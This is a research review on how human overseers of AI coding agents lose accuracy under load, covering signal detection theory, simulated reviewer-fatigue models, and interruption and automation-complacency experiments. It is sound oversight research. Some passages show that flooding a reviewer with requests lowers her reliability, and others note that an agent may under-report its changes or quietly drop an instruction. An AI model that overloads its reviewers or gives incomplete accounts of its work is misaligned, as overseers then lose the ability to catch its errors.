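| 1 in 500 | 49.9 | 17% | 0.2% |

Her ability is the same in every row, and the calculation does not include tiredness or carelessness. When danger is rare, almost every request that alarms her is harmless, so she gains by approving. But the costs in the formula are the ones she feels. If she bears the delay from a refusal and someone else bears the damage from a miss, she will approve more requests than her organisation would want.

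The theory also shows why a fall in the hit rate is hard to interpret on its own. A reviewer whose hit rate drops from 84% to 58% may have become more willing to approve requests, in which case her false alarm rate should drop too. If her false alarm rate stays at 16%, her d′ has fallen from 2 to about 1.2, and she has become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Clearer information might help with lost sensitivity, while a shift in the criterion calls for fewer harmless prompts or different incentives. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that researchers who evaluate AI decision aids should look at the criterion as well as overall performance.

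According to *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), a person aided by an alarm system should use two criteria, requiring less evidence of danger after an alarm than without one. Suppose 1 request in 50 is dangerous, and a second model flags 90% of the dangerous requests and 10% of the harmless ones. About 1 in 6 flagged requests is then dangerous, and the overseer should examine each closely. Only about 1 in 440 of the rest is dangerous, and she should approve nearly all of them. To an observer, this sensible behaviour would look much like complacency. It is sensible only if she and the second model make different mistakes. If the same disguised requests fool both, the flag helps less than these figures suggest.

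### Reviewers who wear out

Signal detection theory in this basic form treats sensitivity as fixed, so the 200th prompt is no harder to judge than the first. Machine learning researchers used to make the same assumption when they studied *learning to defer*, in which a system learns to make some decisions itself and hand others to a human expert. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) traces the idea to Chow's 1957 work on classifiers that may decline to answer. Madras and colleagues (2018) accounted for what the expert would do with the cases handed over, and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) worked out a sound way to train such a system. The ideal rule is to hand over a case when the expert is at least as likely as the machine to be right about it. In the standard version, the expert's chance of being right depends on the case, not on how many cases she has already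 seen.

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, dropped that assumption. Their simulated expert's accuracy rises during a brief warm-up, peaks and then declines along an S-shaped curve to a floor. In one version it starts at 80%, peaks at 95% and can fall towards 50%. Only the cases she handles tire her, and she doesn't recover until the next session. Each handover therefore makes later ones less useful, so the system has to plan ahead and save her for the cases where she adds most. Their method was more accurate than earlier ones when the AI handled the same share of cases, but every expert in the comparison followed an accuracy curve that the researchers had written.

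In June 2026, Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, applied the idea to approval prompts. An automatic guard gives each action that an agent proposes a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold go ahead, and a person reviews the rest. The reviewer's reliability, meaning the chance that she stops a dangerous action, is

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

where n is the number of actions she has reviewed and C is her capacity. With a capacity of 25, she catches everything for the first 25 reviews. She then loses two percentage points with each review, is down to 60% by the 45th, and stays at 20% from the 65th.

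Turan ran this model on 125 actions, such as installing a package or deploying to a test server, and varied the threshold. With a reviewer capacity of 25, the best policy sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when the reviewer saw every action. With a capacity of 50, the best policy sent 72% of the actions and let 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% when the reviewer saw every action.

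More checking can do harm, even though an exhausted reviewer still catches one dangerous action in five, because some of the extra actions she checks are harmless. A harmless action at the front of the queue moves every later action back one place. The 40 reviews on the falling part of the curve each lose 0.02 of reliability, so if all 40 actions were dangerous, she would miss 0.8 more of them on average. Another dangerous action also tires her, but in this model the chance of catching it always outweighs the reliability lost on the others. If the guard could recognise every harmless action, there would be no reason to keep any dangerous action from her. Turan's guard could not, so reducing her load also let some dangerous actions through without review.

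Turan assumed the decline instead of measuring it, and the reviewers were simulated. The inverted U, with safety rising and then falling as the reviewer sees more, follows from that assumption, as Turan acknowledges. The percentages are weak evidence about real work. Two-thirds of the actions in the set count as dangerous, because Turan chose hard cases and included actions that merely need approval. The model also overstates a fresh reviewer's accuracy by assuming she never errs. The labels are one person's judgement. When Turan had a language model label the same actions in the roles of three different reviewers, the three sets of labels agreed only moderately, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Such disagreement is a problem for any hit rate, since people have to agree on which actions are dangerous before they can count the ones a reviewer missed.

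A more basic gap in Turan's model is that reliability covers only dangerous actions. The model has no false alarm rate, so it can't distinguish a reviewer who approves everything from one who answers at random. Tired people may also raise more false alarms, whereas the worry with approval prompts is that people approve too readily. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning.

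Still, the mechanism requires only that reliability fall somewhat as load rises, whatever the shape of the decline. Anyone who can raise the volume of requests can therefore make the reviewer less reliable, which is a security risk.

Mou and colleagues' system does not assume a curve. It tracks whether the expert's recent decisions were right and gives her fewer cases when her record gets worse, so it could adapt to a reviewer who tires before lunch and recovers afterwards. They too used simulated experts, though for one task they based the drift on real people who had labelled images. Their method also depends on someone checking the expert's decisions afterwards, and a developer who approves a command seldom learns whether she should have refused it unless something breaks.

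### What the models assume, and how to check

The models disagree about what changes in a person as her load grows.

| Model | Assumption about the person | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Fan-out | Each interaction takes the same time however many streams she has | Time per review, with the number of agents varied |
| Queue | She never hurries, and every review is correct | Review time and missed errors at different backlogs |
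| Signal detection | Her sensitivity is fixed, and she shifts her criterion to suit the odds and costs | Hit and false alarm rates, with the share of dangerous requests varied |
| Turan; Zhang and colleagues | Reliability falls with the number of items reviewed and doesn't recover within the session | Hit and false alarm rates by position in the session, with and without breaks |

Logs from coding tools could supply the review times fairly easily, but they don't show which approved actions were dangerous, and a hit rate can't be calculated without that. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes a similar criticism of reports on how much code agents produce behind human checks, because the volume doesn't show how deeply anyone reviewed the code or whether the check ever changed a decision. Researchers have also rarely tested whether findings about reviewing short suggestions apply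 to agents that work on their own.

Someone who has reviewed 100 prompts has usually also been working longer than someone who has reviewed 20, so a study has to vary the number of prompts and the hours worked separately to show which one matters. Turan proposes a study that would fit the reliability curve to real reviewers.

Such a study needs many prompts when dangerous ones are rare. In the earlier example of 200 prompts with 4 dangerous ones, the only possible hit rates are 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%. If the developer stops all four, the formula for d′ gives infinity, so researchers conventionally replace 4 out of 4 with 3.5 out of 4. Estimating a hit rate of 58% to within about 14 percentage points takes about 50 dangerous prompts, which means 2,500 prompts in total if 1 in 50 is dangerous.

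Experiments that measure how many dangerous requests people catch have to plant some, and planting more saves time. But signal detection theory predicts that planting more also raises the share that people catch. The reviewer in the table above stops 85% of dangerous requests when 1 in 10 is dangerous and 58% when 1 in 50 is, with the same ability to tell dangerous requests from safe ones. If she notices how often dangerous requests appear, a short test with many of them will make her look more reliable than she is in her normal work.

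## Laboratory experiments on interruptions and notifications

A person can return promptly to a suspended task and still resume at the wrong step. Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, produced this error with interruptions of only a few seconds. They had 300 university students repeat a cycle of seven small judgements in the order of the letters in UNRAVEL. At U, students decided whether a character was underlined or in italics, at N whether a letter was near the start of the alphabet or far from it, and at R whether a character was red or yellow. Every screen contained the material for all seven judgements, so students had to remember which one was due. About once every six steps, a box appeared and they had to type a few letters or digits before continuing.

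Interruptions that required typing four characters took 4.4 seconds on average. On the first step afterwards, students chose the wrong judgement 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% on later steps. Interruptions that required typing two letters took 2.8 seconds, and the error rates were 4.3% on the first step and 2.0% on later steps. The students hardly slowed down. Their first response took 3.04 seconds instead of 2.73 after the four-character interruptions, and they showed no measurable delay after the two-letter ones.

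Interruptions made the students lose their place, but when they picked the right step, they answered it as accurately as they did without an interruption. If this carries over to reviewing, the developer who comes back from an approval prompt should assess the next line of code as well as before, but may be wrong about which checks she has already done. After an interruption, the students were more likely to repeat the step they had just finished than to skip the next one. If the developer makes the same error, she might lose a few minutes rerunning a test, or do damage by rerunning a command that moves data.

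The two-letter interruption took no longer than one ordinary step, so fading memory can't explain the errors by itself. Altmann and colleagues suggest that thinking about one step normally brings the next to mind, and that anything else that takes over a person's attention breaks this link.

### Longer and more demanding interruptions

In *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008) measured the resumption lag, the time people take to resume a task after an interruption. Twelve students programmed a simulated video recorder by clicking buttons in a fixed order. Every few seconds the recorder vanished, and they had to follow a moving aeroplane symbol with the mouse for 3, 8 or 13 seconds. Their first click back on the recorder took 1.55 seconds on average, compared with 0.95 seconds between clicks when they were not interrupted.

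A second experiment, also with 12 students, extended the interruptions to 58 seconds. The lag rose quickly at first and then levelled off. The researchers' fitted curve is

lag = 1,032 + 189 × ln(d)

where d is the length of the interruption in seconds and the lag is in milliseconds. It gives 1.24 seconds after a 3-second interruption, 1.52 after 13 seconds and 1.80 after 58. Clicks on the wrong button rose from 2% after the shortest interruptions to 10% after the longest.

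This curve helps explain why some earlier experiments found that an interruption's length didn't matter. Gillie and Broadbent (1989) used interruptions of 30 seconds and 2.75 minutes, and neither harmed performance. The steep part of the curve is over by 30 seconds. They also compared overall speed before and after the interruption, which hides a half-second delay on a single click.

In the third experiment, Monk and colleagues varied what 36 students did during the interruption. One group looked at a blank screen, another tracked the aeroplane, and a third listened to letters and judged whether each came before or after the previous one in the alphabet. The average lags were 1.32, 1.61 and 1.79 seconds, respectively. Each extra second of interruption added 39 milliseconds to the lag in the letter group but only 11 to 13 in the other two, and the letter group made more wrong clicks. The researchers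 explained that the letter task left people no spare capacity to rehearse what they had been doing.

An overseer probably loses more of her suspended review the more carefully she examines an approval request, because thinking a request through is more like the letter task, while a quick yes is more like the blank screen. This gives her an incentive to approve requests quickly.

The delays in these experiments are tiny, but people writing stories on a word processor have taken 10 to 15 seconds to return to full speed after an interruption.

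### Attention left on the first task

Monk's group treated the interrupting task as an obstacle and recorded performance on it mainly to check that people were doing it. Leroy's *Why is it so hard to do my work?* (2009) instead studied how an earlier task affects a later one. Jarrett's *The surprising benefits of time pressure at work* (2009) describes Leroy's two experiments.

In the first experiment, 84 undergraduates did a word task and then appraised the CVs of job candidates. Some got a version of the word task they could finish, and others got an impossible one. Leroy also put half of them under time pressure by telling them other people had struggled to finish in the five minutes allowed. Between the two tasks, the students decided whether strings of letters were real words, some of which came from the first task. Anyone who recognised those words unusually fast was probably still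 thinking about that task. Leroy calls this *attention residue*.

The students who had finished the word task under time pressure showed the least residue. In the second experiment, with 78 undergraduates, the same group did best at appraising the CVs. Finishing without time pressure didn't help. Leroy's explanation is that people who finish a task under time pressure feel sure it is done and can stop thinking about it. The developer who breaks off a review to look at a database command lacks that certainty, because the interruption leaves the review unfinished.

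Attention residue differs from the better-known claim that people remember unfinished tasks better than finished ones, which comes from experiments Zeigarnik published in 1927. Researchers who pooled later attempts to replicate that result found no memory advantage for unfinished tasks, but found that people tend to return to them.

Leroy and Glomb went on to study interruptions directly in *Tasks Interrupted*, measuring how well people did the interrupting task. Some participants expected to have to hurry when they returned to their first task, while others expected plenty of time. According to UW Bothell's *An ongoing study on the success of staying focused* (2024), those who expected to hurry processed information less carefully, failed to notice errors, and were less likely to find the best option when deciding from memory.

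This experiment comes closest of any in this section to measuring an overseer's judgement. Both groups broke off a task, so the difference between them comes from expecting to hurry rather than from the interruption. That makes it more relevant to someone running several agents, who usually expects to hurry. While she checks the database command, she knows that the frontend review is waiting and that other sessions will soon need her. The experiment suggests that she might judge the command better if she felt free to let the other work wait.

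### Essays, reading and decisions

Foroughi, Werner and colleagues (2014), in *Do Interruptions Affect Quality of Work?*, measured the quality of a longer piece of work, whereas most earlier research on interruptions had measured time and errors. Each of 54 students wrote three short essays, with 12 minutes to outline each one and 12 minutes to write it. The researchers interrupted the outlining of one essay, the writing of another, and neither stage of the third. During an interrupted stage, the student stopped three times for a minute each to solve problems such as sums, and got the lost time back afterwards. Two graders who didn't know which essays had been interrupted marked them on a six-point scale.

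McPherson reports in *Interruptions impact the quality of creative work* that uninterrupted essays scored 3.71 on average, compared with 3.13 for those interrupted during the outline and 3.06 for those interrupted during the writing. Interruptions during the writing also cut the average length from 315 words to 282, while interruptions during the outline barely changed it (307 words). The outline interruptions had harmed some part of the planning, but the researchers couldn't say which.

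In a second experiment, students had extra time, up to 20 minutes for each stage, and all of them finished early. Their essays still scored about half a point lower when they were interrupted. In *Stop Interrupting Me! Distractions Kill Writing Quality* (2014), Foroughi reports that 96% of participants did worse when interrupted and nobody did better, an unusually consistent effect for an experiment of this kind.

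Reviewing depends more on reading than on writing. Earlier studies had found that people who were interrupted while reading could recall and recognise the content of the text just as well afterwards. In *Interruptions Disrupt Reading Comprehension*, Foroughi, Werner and colleagues (2015) point out that understanding a text often also requires connecting information from different parts of it, and they found that interruptions impaired this kind of comprehension. The developer in the earlier price-check example needs it too, because she has to connect a line in the frontend with what the server does when the order arrives. She might remember every function she read and still miss that the server never checks the price.

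*The effect of interruption on the decision-making process* reports that interrupting people during a decision did not make their choices worse overall or change how they gathered information. The results fit the idea that people remembered part of what they had learned before the interruption and combined it with what they read afterwards. Remembering only part of the information can be enough when any reasonable sample of the facts leads to the same choice, but it is less likely to be enough when the answer depends on a single detail, as it usually does in a search for a rare error.

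### Alerts that nobody answers

All of these experiments made people stop and do something else, but Stothart, Mitchum and Yehnert (2015) tested the effect of phone alerts that people ignored. More than 150 students took a test of sustained attention, according to the Benton Institute's *Push Notifications Are as Distracting as Phone Calls*. Digits appear one after another, and the participant presses a key for every digit except a specified one. The students took the test twice, and some received calls or texts on their own phones during the second round.

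Students who received calls were 28% more likely to make an error than in the first round, and those who received texts were 23% more likely. Students who received neither got 7% worse, probably from boredom. Almost all the students had set their phones to vibrate, and they didn't take them out or look at them. The Association for Psychological Science's *You're A Distracted Driver Even When You Ignore That Text* compares the effect of these notifications to that of answering the phone. Hardly anyone in the experiment answered, so that comparison relies on other studies.

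The test is somewhat like answering approval prompts, because participants give the same response again and again and must hold it back on rare occasions. The alerts seem to have made holding back harder, although the students didn't act on them. The researchers attribute this to thoughts unrelated to the task that an alert sets off, such as who might be calling.

Fournier, Fournel and colleagues (2026) tried to find out what gives an alert this power in *Attention hijacked*, published in *Computers in Human Behavior*. Dolan (2026) describes the design in *New psychology research reveals the cognitive cost of smartphone notifications*. The researchers randomly assigned 180 university students to three groups of 60. The students did a *Stroop task*, naming the ink colour of words that spelled the name of a different colour, while phone-style notifications popped up on the screen.

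The first group believed that the researchers had linked participants' phones to the computer and that the messages were their own. The second group saw realistic notifications that they knew belonged to someone else. The third saw blurred, unreadable ones that moved the same way. Any slowing in the third group must come from the sudden movement. Any additional slowing in the second group would come from what people have learned to associate with notifications, and any further slowing in the first group would come from personal relevance.

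Notifications slowed responses in all three groups, and slowed them most in the group who thought the messages were their own. The slowing lasted about seven seconds, though people lost only part of that time. The students received more than 100 notifications a day on average. If each notification had the same effect outside the laboratory, they would think somewhat more slowly for roughly 12 minutes a day.

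Students who received more notifications and checked their phones more often were more easily distracted, while total screen time was a weak predictor. Frequent notifications may make people more distractible, or easily distracted people may check their phones more. The part of the effect that comes from sudden movement should apply to any pop-up that a person overseeing agents sees. How relevant she finds an agent's alert probably depends on what the last few alerts were about. The study measured response speed and pupil size, so it does not show whether a reviewer would miss more in those seven seconds.

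### Why some people work faster when interrupted

Some experiments have found that people work faster when interrupted. In Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, 48 people, most of them German university students, played a personnel manager just back from holiday. In each of three rounds they answered 12 emails with the help of a fact sheet. In two of the rounds a "supervisor" interrupted them with questions about every two minutes, by phone or instant message. The questions were either on the same topic as the emails, such as how many employees were in that day, or on a different one, such as how many hot dogs to order for a party.

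| Measure | No interruptions | Same topic | Different topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes to answer the emails | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Average errors | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Stress, on a scale to 20 | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration, on a scale to 20 | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |

In an experiment by Mark and colleagues, people worked about 10% faster when interrupted and made no more errors, but they reported more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort. The researchers think people speed up and write less to make up for the time they expect to lose.

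These times exclude the minutes people spent on the interruptions, so interrupted people may well have taken longer overall. The errors were slips such as typos and misspelled names, which give little idea of whether the replies were correct. The paper did not find that people need about 23 minutes to get back to a task after an interruption, though it is often cited for that claim. The nearest figure is 22.8 minutes, the average time people took to complete a round of emails without interruptions.

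Other researchers have not always found the same pattern. A 2010 working paper sums up its contrary results in its title, *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time, But Don't Affect Stress, Pressure or Flow*.

Findings differ partly because researchers time different things. Those who time the first action after an interruption usually find a delay, but timing the whole task gives people a chance to catch up. Students in Monk's experiment were slow on the first click after each interruption, but their other clicks averaged 0.51 seconds apart in interrupted trials, compared with 0.95 seconds in uninterrupted ones.

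The kind of task matters at least as much. An email of 30 words is nearly self-contained, and the fact sheet stayed available throughout, so the participants had little to keep in mind when the supervisor called. Someone writing an essay, or reading something that depends on connecting several parts, has to keep those parts in mind. Monk and colleagues cite an experiment by Speier, Valacich and Vessey (1999), in which interruptions helped people make decisions on simple tasks and hurt them on complex ones.

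Altmann and colleagues suggest that an interruption might also reduce errors by making people more alert, pushing them into a different way of working, or preventing a vigilance decrement. For the last of these they cite Ariga and Lleras (2011), who argued that people get used to a task and that a short break makes them take up its goal afresh. An overseer who has been watching one quiet session for an hour might therefore benefit from an interruption that would disrupt her if she were halfway through a difficult review.

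Because the results depend so much on the task, an average across all interruption studies would mean little. It would combine times in milliseconds from a video-recorder task with marks for essays. Pooling makes more sense within a narrower topic. *Distractions in digital reading* (2025), for example, is a meta-analysis (a statistical summary) of 32 studies of distraction while reading on a screen. Even narrow topics can be hard to summarise, though. In at least 28 studies, researchers have interrupted people who were searching for a target among distractors, a task close to what a reviewer does, and some of the results contradict one another.

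### How far these tasks are from reviewing an agent's work

Nearly all the participants were students doing a task they had learned minutes earlier. An experienced developer knows her own code, which should make it easier to resume after an interruption, but she also has more to keep track of than the seven letters of a familiar word. It is unclear which difference matters more, so the effects may differ in size for developers even if their direction is the same.

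The sessions were also short, at half an hour in Altmann's study and an hour and a half in Mark's. Mark's participants reported more stress after only about 20 minutes of interrupted work, and Mark and colleagues note that they can't tell whether people would get used to the interruptions or feel worse over time. That is probably the most important gap for an overseer who answers requests all day.

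The researchers also removed one of an overseer's main defences, the option to delay an interruption. In the UNRAVEL and video recorder experiments, the interruption replaced the task on the screen at once, and Mark's participants were told to answer the supervisor immediately. The developer can usually let a request wait, so she may lose less than these participants did, but only if she does so.

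Few of these experiments asked people to judge someone else's work. Leroy's students appraised CVs, and Leroy and Glomb recorded whether people noticed errors, but most of the other participants produced their own work or pressed keys in response to simple stimuli. If hurried people report fewer errors, they may have become worse at telling errors from correct work (lower sensitivity) or only less willing to report them (a shifted criterion). To separate the two, an experimenter would have to interrupt people while they review material with planted errors, and count false alarms as well as hits.

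## Simulator experiments with people who watch several automated systems

In simulator studies of automation, a participant does several jobs on one screen, such as steering with a joystick, managing fuel and watching gauges with help from an automated monitor. The researchers decide when something goes wrong and when the monitor fails to notice it, so they can count how many of these failures the participant catches. Because the jobs compete for attention, the researchers can also see which one gets worse when another gets harder.

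### Failures that people stop noticing

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested whether people stop checking automation. In four 30-minute flight simulator sessions, forty people steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems and detected a set share of the malfunctions. That share stayed low or high throughout for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

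When people also had to steer and manage fuel, those whose automation performed consistently were, after about 20 minutes, substantially worse at catching the malfunctions it missed than those whose automation varied in performance. When people only had to watch the systems, they caught the failures very efficiently with either kind of automation, so they could evidently recognise the malfunctions.

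Some of the people with consistent automation had automation that was consistently poor, so trust earned by a good record can't be the whole explanation. They may have settled into a habit of checking the gauges only occasionally, and a change in reliability would disrupt that habit. The developer is in a similar position when she writes her own code or responds to other sessions while an agent works. Someone whose only job is to review one agent's output is closer to the people who did well, at least for the first half hour.

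Missed failures alone do not prove complacency, because a person with three tasks should look less often at the one that rarely needs intervention. To show that participants looked too rarely, researchers would need to compare how often they looked with how often looking would have been worthwhile.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not cure it. They also covered automation bias, which can make a person overlook a problem because the aid didn't flag it, or act on wrong advice. Experts and teams are prone to this bias too, and training and instructions don't prevent it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks that overseers stay aware of automation bias, but if the review is right, awareness alone is a weak safeguard.

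People don't always depend on automation more over time, though. In Wohleber's (2019) *Vigilance and Automation*, people overseeing several drones came to depend on the automation less on one task. Wohleber still warned of a vigilance decrement on such missions, and people in high distress did worse in the more demanding conditions. An overseer who misses more errors late in a shift may therefore be tired rather than too trusting.

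### Alerts that are often wrong

An automated monitor can miss a problem or raise a false alarm. Researchers call a person's dependence on its alarms *compliance* and dependence on its silence *reliance*. In the simplest theory, false alarms reduce only compliance, so people respond to alarms slowly or not at all, and misses reduce only reliance, so people keep checking when no alarm has sounded.

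Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students keep a drifting ball on target with a joystick while watching a gauge that had to stay within a range, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800. The gauge took some arithmetic to read and left its range in half of the 80 trials. Some students had no aid, and others heard a voice when an automated aid detected a failure. The aid was right on either every trial or 60% of them. When it was right on 60%, its errors were either all false alarms or all misses, and students knew which to expect.

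| Aid | Sensitivity (d′) | Seconds to report a failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.82 |
| Always right | 3.20 | 0.42 |
| 60% right, errors all false alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 |
| 60% right, errors all misses | 2.61 | 0.88 |

Students whose aid raised false alarms were worse at telling failures from normal readings than students with no aid, and took more than twice as long to report failures. They reported 93% of failures but also accepted about a third of the false alarms, giving an overall false alarm rate of about 30%. Students whose aid missed failures did not differ significantly from the unaided group on either measure. They caught 95% of the failures that the aid missed, because they kept watching the gauge, but their steering suffered.

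False alarms also reduced reliance on the aid. Students whose aid gave false alarms but never missed a failure steered worse than unaided students, even while the aid was silent and they could have ignored the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are more noticeable than misses, so people may conclude that the whole system is error-prone.

A smaller bias towards false alarms over misses can help. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) reports experiments in which student pilots steered while watching a traffic display that warned of possible collisions. The system classified 75% of the aircraft correctly. In one experiment, it made 10 misses and 10 false alarms per 80 aircraft. In another, it made 4 misses and 16 false alarms, and pilots complied less with the alerts but steered better and judged conflicts more accurately.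 These false alarms affected about half of the harmless aircraft, compared with 80% of the harmless trials in Dixon's experiment. Hesitating also helped the pilots because a conflict becomes easier to judge as the aircraft get closer, whereas a developer who hesitates over an approval prompt learns nothing new unless she investigates.

Wickens and Colcombe cite research showing that people do better without an aid once it is correct less than around 75% of the time, and warn that people may go on depending on it anyway. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley tested aids that were 60%, 85% and 96% reliable, and found that the two more reliable ones improved detection. They also cite findings that people with an aid perform well below the best that they and the aid could achieve together.

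The 75% figure is a poor guide for approval prompts because it comes from experiments in which failures are common. When danger is rare, even an automatic reviewer that never flags anything is right almost every time. Wickens and Colcombe express the same threshold as a d′ of about 1.35, which doesn't depend on how common danger is. The second model in the earlier example, which flagged 90% of dangerous requests and 10% of harmless ones, has a d′ of about 2.6, well above the threshold. Yet about five in six of its flags were false alarms, a higher proportion than in either experiment. The model could be worth having and still lead the developer to doubt its warnings.

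### Returning to a system that kept running

The video recorder in Monk's experiments did not change while the students were away from it. An aircraft, a robot or a coding agent keeps going while its supervisor is away, so she has to find out what happened as well as remember what she was doing.

For *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (2005), St. John, Smallman and Manes asked 35 people to watch a simulated naval airspace with about 50 aircraft and report significant changes, such as a new aircraft appearing or an unidentified one turning towards their ship. Five times in each 15-minute scenario, the screen went blank for 30 seconds or two minutes while the aircraft kept moving. Participants took 34% longer to report changes that happened during these gaps than changes that happened while the screen was on, even excluding the time the screen was blank.

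St. John and Smallman (2006) report in *Getting Back Up to Speed* that people without any help missed as many as 48% of the changes that occurred during gaps in watching and 30% of those that occurred while they were watching. St. John and Smallman attribute this to *change blindness*, the difficulty people have in spotting a change when something hides the moment it occurs. People store little detail about a scene, so when they return, they have no earlier picture to compare with the current one. They also tend to overestimate their ability to notice changes.

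The researchers gave some participants software to help them catch up. One group could replay the gap at 20 times normal speed. The replay made them slower than people with no help, but they used it more than 30 times per scenario and showed no sign of giving it up. Another group, who saw a red triangle on every aircraft that had changed, missed few changes but often had to guess what had changed, and made more errors than anyone else. People with a running list that named each aircraft and described its change missed no changes. They still needed about 10 seconds to report each change that happened during a gap, compared with one second for a change they saw happen, probably because they returned to several changes at once.

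Scrolling back through an agent's transcript is something like watching a replay, and a badge that marks new activity in a session resembles the red triangle. A short account of what the agent changed and why would be closest to the successful list. But the simulator's list was complete and accurate because the researchers had scripted the changes. An agent's account of its own work may leave something out, and a list of altered files doesn't show which changes matter. St. John and Smallman warn that automatic detection depends on a good definition of a significant change.

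The length of the absence also matters. *Measuring the after effects of disruption on task performance* (2017), a study at Sandia National Laboratories, found that interruptions of 30 seconds to two minutes harmed reading, visual search and monitoring. In the monitoring task, the harm did not increase linearly with the length of the interruption. The researchers suggest that there may be a threshold that comes sooner when the situation changes faster. If so, a minute away might matter little during a long test run but a great deal while an agent is altering a database.

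### Adding robots, drones and vehicles

*On the Impact of Interruptions During Multi-Robot Supervision Tasks*, by Dahiya, Cai and colleagues, reports an experiment that varied both interruptions and the number of robots. Its 39 participants watched video from either 4 or 9 mobile robots and reported any that stopped, circled or turned from side to side. In some rounds a notification called them away to answer questions about a faulty robot, and in others it called them away to copy out a message to a colleague.

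The interruptions raised people's reported workload, and the unrelated messages raised it most. Neither kind of interruption measurably changed how many faults people reported or how fast, but the number of robots did. Most people watching four robots reported more than 70% of the faults, and people watching nine reported a smaller share.

The study gives limited reassurance about interruptions because the researchers paused the timer for a fault while the participant was away. That is a fair way to measure how fast people respond once they return, but a real fault keeps doing damage in the meantime. Dahiya and colleagues also point out that people could recognise each fault from what a robot was doing at that moment. They didn't have to remember anything from before the interruption. But an agent that has quietly stopped following one of the developer's instructions looks normal to anyone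 who has forgotten the instruction.

In most monitoring work, more machines also mean more faults to deal with. In *Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024), an Aalborg University study, the fault rate stayed the same as the number of machines changed. The 21 participants watched three or six simulated robots on a map, with or without warning icons. Every five seconds, one robot began to stray from its path, and six seconds later it either corrected itself or stopped.

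With six robots and no warnings, the median participant let two robots stop in a session of two and a half minutes. With warnings, the median was zero. Warnings helped people redirect a straying robot about two seconds faster when there were six robots and one second faster when there were three. The extra robots did harm by giving people more places to look, and a warning in a fixed place largely solved that problem. However, these warnings were always correct, unlike those in Dixon's experiment.

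Participants also rated the robots' automation as more capable when there were six robots. One possible reason is that overseers who can't get to every robot in time see more of them recover by themselves. If so, overload could make overseers trust a system more while leaving them less able to check it.

In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) asked people to give help as well as notice problems. The 23 participants guided simulated self-driving vehicles through road works, with one to four vehicles requesting help at once and two minutes to deal with them all. As the number of requests increased, participants missed more of them and the vehicles waited longer. Reported workload rose from 5.5 to 9.5 on a 20-point scale. The help also got worse. A measure of how far each vehicle strayed from the middle of its lane rose from 100 with one request to 117 with two and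 134 with three, though it was 125 with four.

People did best when they picked one of several routes the vehicle suggested, which is closer to answering an approval prompt than drawing a route by hand is. They neglected fewer requests and kept the vehicles closer to the middle of the lane. But the researchers assumed that the vehicle could still plan workable routes, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether people would notice a bad suggestion.

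Changes in the number of machines may affect operators as well as the number itself. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 drones and asked for the colour of the one that vanished. When the number fell by two, people tended to report a higher workload than when they had been watching the smaller number all along. Such small changes barely affected accuracy, though jumps of eight or more drones lowered it. The differences in workload were modest, but they suggest that closing one of several agent sessions may not reduce workload immediately. Hunt and colleagues add that software could do most of this monitoring in practice, leaving people to assign tasks and deal with new problems.

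Other recent work focuses on how operators feel or how quickly they respond. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) found that people had lower situation awareness and a higher workload when monitoring aerial vehicles than when monitoring ground vehicles. Touch signals improved awareness without adding to workload. Both measures came from questionnaires, not from counts of hazards caught. In *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026), a nursing robot passed each of its failures to one of two operators, who paused another task to help. The researchers measured how long the failures lasted, which reflects the delay but not the quality of the operator's decision.

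### Work without a gauge to read

Nearly all of these tasks have a right answer that a person can see. Dixon and colleagues note that the gauges in earlier drone simulations had red and green zones and took almost no thought to read. Reading the gauge in their own study took arithmetic, but students still reported a failure within a second or two. By contrast, if an AI agent proposes to delete a database table, the developer may need several minutes to find out whether anything still uses the table. If the agent proposes a plan for reorganising the code, competent reviewers may disagree about whether it is good, and it may take months to find out who was right.

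People are probably more likely to miss errors when checking takes effort. Dixon's students made up for an aid that missed failures: they glanced at the gauge themselves, and steered somewhat worse as a result. To do the same for an automatic reviewer, the developer would have to read everything the agent does, which is the work the reviewer is supposed to save her.

The developer also gets much less feedback than Dixon's students, whose screen flashed green or red after every trial to show whether they had been right. That helped them learn how far to trust the aid. The developer notices most false alarms, because each one interrupts her over something harmless, but she seldom learns of a miss. She could easily come to resent a reviewer that catches most dangerous commands and trust a quieter one that lets them through.

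Failures were also far more common in the simulators than they would be for an overseer whose agents seldom err. They occurred in half of Dixon's trials, and Dahiya's robots were faulty about 30% of the time. Signal detection theory predicts that people miss a larger share of failures when failures are rare, so the detection rates from these studies are probably too high for such an overseer.

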